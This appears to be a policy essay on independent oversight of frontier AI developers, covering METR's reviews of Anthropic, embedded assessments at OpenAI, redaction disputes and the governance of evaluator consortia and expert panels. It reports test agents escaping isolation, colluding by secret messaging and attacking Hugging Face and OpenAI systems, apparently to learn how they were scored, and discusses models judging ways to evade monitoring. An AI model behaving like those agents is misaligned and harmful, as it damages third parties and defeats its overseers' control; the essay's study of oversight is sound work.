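The reassurance came partly from the models' limits. In one test, Rein asked models to sort good ideas for evading Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for a human researcher on a small sample. Rein also wrote that much of the confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. The verdict described early March, and because it relied partly on what models couldn't yet do, it can become outdated quickly as they improve.

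Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version, so most of the colleagues who might have questioned its conclusions couldn't read the full argument. METR published more of the findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The developers that took part in that wider exercise had to approve any non-public information the report disclosed.

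A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. They also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the published account to 22 October. Two exercises are a small sample, and nobody ran a remote test alongside them for comparison. Still, both companies had good reason to find these flaws themselves, and in each case one or two outsiders found some that the company had missed.

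### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

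The investigators had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. Their first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. Their second draft said the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set. Evaluators can evidently get more data by writing down what is missing, at least from a company that wants the work to look credible.

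The investigation was still severely limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the researchers answered seven agreed questions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They could not query the model most involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Most of that analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

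OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The first page included a statement that was much more useful to readers than blacked-out text alone. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted it.

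OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

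The footnote is rare direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what an evaluator writes. A conflict-of-interest form would not have revealed this pressure, because it could exist even if none of the three owned shares or wanted a job. METR may well be right that the substance survived, but the people who made those judgment calls are poorly placed to confirm it, because people underestimate their own bias, as Moore and colleagues found.

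### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under its pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks and said that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

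The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, commits its signatories to less. A developer could keep its pledge to work with outside evaluators through an ordinary testing contract. This difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as a way to meet the accord.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company therefore wrote its own terms. OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

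### The two companies' terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools roughly as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

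OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four assessors named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they are the best ones to compare with METR's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
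| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | Risk assessments | The company's own alignment evaluations |
| Payment | None | None; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
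| Publication | No veto | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves the individuals who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, but a medical panel would not let a drug company vet its members, and a developer could use this power to keep out a difficult critic.

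The restriction on internal-only models is the most damaging item in the table. Evaluators need access inside the company largely because models can be dangerous there before anyone outside can use them, and the model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read it.

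Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger and longer placement, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports.

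*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about conversations that Apollo also accepted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is partly justified because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it gives OpenAI control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, since people usually mention what the documents leave out. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

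METR's assignment at OpenAI is in-depth but narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Helping a company improve its models is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to judging.

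OpenAI's September principles ask assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication, and the November agreements include disclosure periods. Some delay is sensible because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. With no limit on the delay, however, a report could be held for half a year, by which time few people may still use the model it describes. A fixed maximum delay, with assessors free to announce that a report is pending, would protect the company without letting it stall until the report is out of date.

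### How METR worded a partial agreement

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had good access to evidence for METR's review of 20 October, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

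METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but, in GRADE's terms, rated the evidence much lower, so a headline saying only that they agreed would be accurate but badly misleading. How long readers can rely on the verdict also depends on METR's reason for agreeing. If the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict weakens with each more capable model, whereas effective safeguards might keep a stronger model safe too.

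The review also dealt well with evidence that readers could not see. METR could not show the examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, but it disclosed that they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can use that information, whereas if they knew only that a company had withheld material, they could not tell whether it was alarming.

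A second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters even to a reader who accepts that the risk was low, because Anthropic set the threshold itself.

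The dispute was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, but said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

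The public sentence contained nothing false, but it left out the doubt expressed in the confidential version, and only someone who had read both could notice. Finding such gaps may be the most valuable thing an evaluator with confidential access does, and it requires no new tests.

Brinsa also reports that the accompanying METR assessment attributed its main finding to "most" of the staff who worked on it. This wording shows a split among the staff that "METR found" would have hidden, and it reveals no confidential information.

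### Redaction and the evidence that Parliament could not see

Anthropic also removed from that assessment most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the gaps were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore can't assume that seeing the redacted evidence would settle the matter.

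On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later with *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), which broadly accepts METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. White says the omitted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and refuses to give the committee the full report. White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

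Anthropic's reason is respectable. If AI is already accelerating AI research dangerously, publishing how would make things worse. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding any commercially awkward fact, and METR is the only outside body that can tell whether the reason is real. The committee had to rely on METR's account of what was missing and Anthropic's explanation of why.

In March, METR (2026) took a step towards a solution by reading Anthropic's unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessing the company's redactions against four criteria. Someone other than the evaluator would have to check the redactions in an evaluator's own report. A government body that already handles such secrets, like Britain's AI Security Institute, could read the full text and publish one paragraph on whether the redactions were justified, without repeating the evaluator's assessment.

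### Objections to the arrangements

The loudest complaint in November was that OpenAI had promised more. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not the September pledge, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign of retreat.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

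OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to staff outside the approved list and seek official statements on what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even so, the access can still fall short of what an employee has. A pilot with narrow access is a reasonable start, and the fair test is whether the assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 is as broad as they say it will be.

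OpenAI also dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, cites the company's latest firings in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and giving trade secrets to an evaluator can still do harm. But embedded evaluators depend on candour from staff, and a dismissal teaches other employees to consult management before they speak. Employees who answer an evaluator's questions need written protection from retaliation before the evaluator arrives, the same protection that the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter seeks for evaluators.

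**METR's closeness to Anthropic.** Gyges rejects the idea that METR can act as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

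The last of these points is the most serious, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank can't make its supervisor leave. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This claim is more modest than the banking comparison, and the record supports it better. METR's autumn reviews contradicted Anthropic on substantive points, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but they did not oblige the company to change anything.

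### Proposals for reports, redactions and escalation

Charnock and colleagues published their proposals in September, before either company announced its terms. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to give the evaluator. Evaluations would run continuously, because periodic visits can miss changes in the models or the controls. They would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

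Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet acted on. The developer would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the support for a conclusion.

The quarterly schedule would keep readers up to date and make a company's silence easier to interpret. If the company decides case by case whether a report appears, readers can't easily tell what a gap means, but if everyone expects a report in January, people will notice its absence and ask why. Regular reports would also make it easier to see whether the company had fixed last quarter's problems, which a single six-week pilot can't show.

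Apollo's contribution is "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. Its agreement with OpenAI allows confidential evidence to be redacted, even when it supports a conclusion, but does not allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This right falls short of publishing the evidence, but every embedded evaluator should ask for it, because it is hard to see what legitimate interest a developer could have in refusing.

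Under the proposals, the developer would also make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings, and would publish which recommendations it meant to adopt, with a plan and later progress reports. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Transluce can already take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly.

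These proposals can reduce the risks of embedded work but not remove them. On-site evaluators will see trade secrets by accident, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting, limits on what evaluators take away, and contractual cooling-off periods. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents are a reason to keep the most confidential material on the developer's premises.

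If the board does nothing, Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body. Confidentiality terms would have to permit this from the start, since an evaluator who finds a danger partway through the work is in a poor position to renegotiate. The government body would also need some power to act. Illinois has taken a partial step with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules. A company can't cancel the next audit after a bad one, but it still hires the auditor.

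## Who sits on AI consortia and expert panels, and how they decide

An embedded evaluator usually speaks for one organisation, but AI consortia and expert panels try to reach joint positions on safety across dozens of organisations or countries. These bodies need rules on who belongs, who decides and what members can do if they disagree, but several of the best-known have published few such rules.

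### Consortia of evaluators and companies

The AI Evaluator Forum has grown from eight members to twelve, by Bak-Coleman's count. Neither AEF-1 nor the forum's September letter explains how an organisation joins, how members vote on a standard, or whether a member that loses a vote can publish its reasons. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest for each evaluation, but it doesn't cover conflicts in writing the standards. Members have such conflicts too, because a standard that describes how they already work wouldn't require them to change and could burden a rival.

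People signed the September letter for themselves and not for their organisations, so the question of voting did not arise. Signatures show who agrees but not how many people declined to sign, and they reveal only some of the signatories' ties. The AI Evaluator Forum identifies Rajiv Dattani as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but doesn't mention his seat on METR's board. The omission breaks no rule, because the forum gives affiliations only to identify people, but a NICE register would normally list both roles.

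MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), gives votes to some types of member but not others. It has more than 125 members, and companies such as Google, Intel and NVIDIA have hosted its meetings. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a company with at least 500 employees pays $90,000 a year, plus a $90,000 joining fee, and gets a vote. A government body or nonprofit of that size pays the same but gets no vote. Academics join free and can vote. These fees predate an increase planned for June 2025.

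Some companies that can vote in MLCommons also sell the models it tests for safety. Non-members can join the working group behind AILuminate, its benchmark for unsafe answers, so critics can argue about the test without paying. But public bodies and charities cannot vote under the membership terms, which contain nothing about conflict-of-interest declarations or minority statements.

MLCommons members elect the board and the working group chairs, according to a notice from executive director David Kanter covering the 2021 to 2023 terms. MLCommons policy also requires each group to have two co-chairs. The organization could easily reserve one of the safety group's co-chair positions for someone with no ties to a developer, much as Schünemann and colleagues suggest for guideline panels whose chair has a conflict of interest.

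### The EU's scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the most detailed rules for any of these bodies. It governs a panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The European Commission chose the members after a public call and announced all 60 on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Each serves for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission appoints a chair whom the members recommend by simple majority. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

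During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban itself has no look-back period, so a person could join the panel the day after leaving a developer. The regulation also doesn't specifically mention shareholdings, though a declaration ought to include them.

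It is also unclear how the ban, which concerns an expert's own contracts, applies to those of the expert's employer. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. Both organisations have agreements to carry out embedded assessments at OpenAI, and the Commission has to decide whether these agreements matter. It can take conflicts into account when it assigns tasks, which is more sensible than a blanket exclusion because the panel needs people who have seen how developers work from the inside.

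The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. If it discussed the July attack on Hugging Face, Wijk would have been one of its best-informed members, but Wijk had also co-written the main outside investigation of the attack. Under NICE's approach, someone in that position could answer the other members' questions and then leave before they judged the investigation.

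An alert needs a simple majority of all 60 panel members, or 31 votes, so a member who is absent or recused in effect counts against it. If 15 members stepped aside, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69%. Under WHO's two-thirds rule, recusals can have the opposite effect.

The Commission justifies the majority requirement by citing the possible consequences for the provider. But an alert only obliges the AI Office to consider the matter, normally within two weeks, and the office can close it without acting. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than a missed danger, which, by the earlier arithmetic on voting thresholds, supports requiring fewer than half the votes. The panel already uses a lower threshold for requesting a developer's documents, which one third of the members, or 20, can authorise.

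A bigger problem is that if the AI Office agrees to the request, it lets only the member leading the task and up to two contributors see those documents. An alert based on confidential evidence could then need at least 28 votes from people who haven't read it. They would have to trust three colleagues, so a vote of 40 to 20 would be a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. The panel could reduce the problem by letting a larger group read the documents on secure premises, but the regulation would have to change first.

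The regulation gives dissenting members no right to publish a minority statement. It leaves voting procedure to the panel's own rules, which may include a "silence procedure", where a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. That suits routine business but would be a bad way to approve an opinion on risk, because silence could mean agreement or inattention. The secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, proposes the panel's rules and must agree to them.

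**Control by the Commission.** The Commission appoints the panel's members, assigns most of their work and receives their advice. Their protections are better than those that failed at ACIP, because the Commission can dismiss a member only in specified circumstances and normally fills the vacancy from a reserve list. But all the terms end together, so a future Commission could decline to renew the whole panel at once. Members are also paid for work on tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Staggered terms and pay for alerts would make it easier for members to tell the Commission something it doesn't want to hear.

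The EU keeps companies off this panel and gives them a place in a separate Advisory Forum. MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page explains that members elect their co-chairs and vote on the forum's rules. This arrangement resembles the Institute of Medicine's preference for using experts with conflicts of interest as consultants, because industry can explain what a rule would cost without voting on whether a model is dangerous.

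### Intergovernmental bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Each sends its own institute, so governments in effect choose the participants. The network published its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It published no voting rule, conflict-of-interest policy or dissent procedure with the guidance.

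The guidance covers automatically graded tests that use existing questions. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Verdicts on frontier models are most disputed in these areas. Some of the omissions are a way to start with something manageable, but a body that publishes only what all ten members accept will tend to offer little on the topics where evaluators most need help.

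UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's partial solution, which is for single institutes to publish on unsettled questions under their own names. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model. France's advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking what decision a test will inform. Readers can therefore see one institute's view without mistaking it for everyone's, though they can't see which of the other nine disagree. Short published replies from those that do would be more useful still.

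**The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. It appointed the current members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

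The panel summarises research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The resolution does not set the majority needed to approve the summary or give members the right to a minority statement. These omissions matter less than they would for a body that had to call a model safe or unsafe, because a summary can include conflicting views.

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers control the text. This protects the report from a government veto but makes it rely heavily on the chair's judgment. Company staff are among the outside reviewers. The published reports describe where experts disagree, but usually not who holds which view or how many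 do, and they contain no voting rule.

| Body | Who chooses members | Conflicts | How it decides | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | No rule found | Disclosed for each evaluation | No rule found | No rule for its own standards |
| MLCommons | Open membership, mostly paid | No rule found | Companies and academics vote | No rule found |
| International Network | Governments | No rule found | No rule found | Institutes publish separately |
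| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Public declarations; no jobs or relevant contracts with providers | Majority of all members for an alert | No right to a minority statement |
| UN panel | General Assembly | Disclosure required | No rule in the resolution | No rule in the resolution |
| *International AI Safety Report* | British government (chair); other governments (advisers) | No rule found | Chair and writers control the text | Described in the text |

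### The Coalition for Health AI

Two disputes show how missing rules on membership and disclosure can damage a body before anyone finds fault with its results. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American group that hospitals and technology companies formed to write standards for medical AI. Its early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. In a *JAMA* article published online in December 2023, several of its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI tools before and after hospitals adopted them. Their co-authors included two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health information technology. Both also held non-voting seats on CHAI's board.

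Small companies worried that large hospitals would run the laboratories while developing their own AI tools, so a start-up might have to submit its product to a competitor for approval. Republicans in Congress took up the complaint. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks told the FDA's head of medical devices that the plan showed signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She pointed to the role of Google and Microsoft.

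CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that the coalition's members also included start-ups and patient groups, and that it wanted many laboratories rather than a single gatekeeper. The two officials gave up their board seats. In October 2024 CHAI published a draft scheme for certifying laboratories, based on an international standard for testing bodies. The scheme would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose tools they tested, and to protect those developers' data.

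The scheme addressed part of the complaint. A start-up would learn from the disclosure that a rival owned the laboratory, but would not gain another laboratory to use. The NICE rule on competing products would go further by keeping the rival out of the decision. The draft also did not change who wrote the standards. In 2025 CHAI began issuing guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and that October the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, told *Politico* that the coalition did not speak for the government.

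Nobody showed that a CHAI laboratory had treated a competitor unfairly, and the network had barely begun work. The critics also had commercial interests, since some sold products the laboratories would have tested. But CHAI had made itself easy to attack by seeking a quasi-official role before deciding who could judge whom. A consortium that wants regulators to rely on its members' verdicts should first publish its rule on judging competitors.

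### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Epoch kept the problems private so developers couldn't train models on the answers. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. In a revised version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation.

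Most readers learned only then, or in the argument that followed in January, that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially also hadn't known that OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

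Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. OpenAI's contract had barred Epoch from revealing it until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch then said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them so it could check scores independently.

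When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But outsiders had difficulty telling an innocent explanation from a bad one, partly because OpenAI had been an undisclosed funder of the benchmark and held most of the answers.

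Epoch did better with its next set of 50 harder problems, disclosing OpenAI's role when it announced them and reserving 20 for independent checks. Reserving problems is the more valuable change because it limits what the funder can do, while disclosure only warns readers. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but an evaluator could make the same mistake with a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Evaluators should refuse any contract that stops them from naming the funder to contributors before work begins.

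### Shared funders, careers and outlook

Epoch's problem was one undisclosed funder, but in his first post Bak-Coleman makes a wider charge about the AI Evaluator Forum's members and maps their links to AI companies and charities. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads Guidelight, a forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman says the map is not exhaustive, and he exempts a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, from the pattern.

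The links are evidence of dependence, but the post doesn't show that any of them distorted a verdict. Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about trust, and there he is persuasive. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that paid for an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Under its policy, METR already judges its staff's ties by how a reasonable outsider would see them, and many outsiders would apply that test just as readily to a whole network.

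Shared funding could also shape which risks receive attention, even if no one slants a result. Open Philanthropy, a major funder in the field, issued a call for proposals on tests of AI capabilities, arguing that such tests were not on track to play the role people expected of them. That may well be right, and the money pays for work that few others would support. But if several evaluators depend on the same funder, the field will develop better tests for the dangers that funder worries about than for others. The National Academies gave a similar warning about medical societies whose funders influence the choice of topic.

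The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and under a law like that, even honest and competent audits could miss important harms.

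Evaluators' shared background could bias them in two directions. People who joined the field because they fear a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while people with friends and former colleagues at a developer may give that developer the benefit of the doubt. There's no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, because the same team could devote too much effort to one kind of risk and still trust the developer too much to handle it. METR's autumn reviews, which criticised Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusions, don't show which bias is stronger, because an unbiased evaluator might have written the same reviews.

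A shortage of qualified people explains much of the overlap. The US government report *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from NTIA, quotes Anthropic as saying that people skilled at attacking models to find their flaws were concentrated inside private AI companies. A panel that recently briefed Congress described the assurance field as "dramatically under-resourced", according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, though Fathom campaigns for verification organisations and has an interest in saying so. Many assessors are also small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* links their size to the risk that they will come to depend on the companies they assess. Barring everyone with a philanthropic grant or a past job at a developer would therefore leave very few people, and might push evaluators towards the worse option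 of taking money from developers.

Scarcity doesn't excuse every overlap, however. The EU allows at most three panel members of any one nationality, but the University of Cambridge reports that five of the 60 members, including the chair, are current or former members of a single research centre there. The five come from different countries, so the nationality limit didn't restrict them. They can't decide a vote on their own, and they may disagree about a lot. But the UN's limit on affiliations targets shared outlook more directly, and a version that also covered recent affiliations would put little burden on a panel of 60.

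In its September letter, the forum asks developers to bring in several evaluators with different viewpoints. The letter's signatories also hold varied views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in facial recognition. This suggests that the forum's demands appeal to more than one school of thought. But most of the signatories don't do the forum's evaluations, so their variety doesn't show that the twelve member organisations are equally varied.

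The letter also asks for these evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas". A developer could meet that request by giving each evaluator a different subject, as OpenAI has largely done with its four assessors. The public then gets only one verdict on each subject, and an error common to all four evaluators would be no easier to find. For the most important questions, two evaluators with different main funders should answer the same question separately. If one is inclined to believe that the risk is serious, or that the developer has it under control, the other should have publicly doubted it.

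## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Whoever pays or chooses an evaluator can put pressure on its verdict. Having two evaluators with different funders answer the same question helps much less if the developer picks both. People in finance and air-pollution research have tried several ways to keep these powers from the company under review, with mixed success.

### Credit ratings, audits and "skilled person" reviews

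Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities, then chose a credit rating agency to grade them and paid it directly. The investors who relied on the grade had no say. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, the ratings and the value of the securities collapsed too.

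We can't tell from the crash how much of the error came from how the agencies were paid, since they could also have honestly misjudged the housing market. But their government designation didn't stop them from competing on leniency. California should consider this because its new framework lets the state designate evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one.

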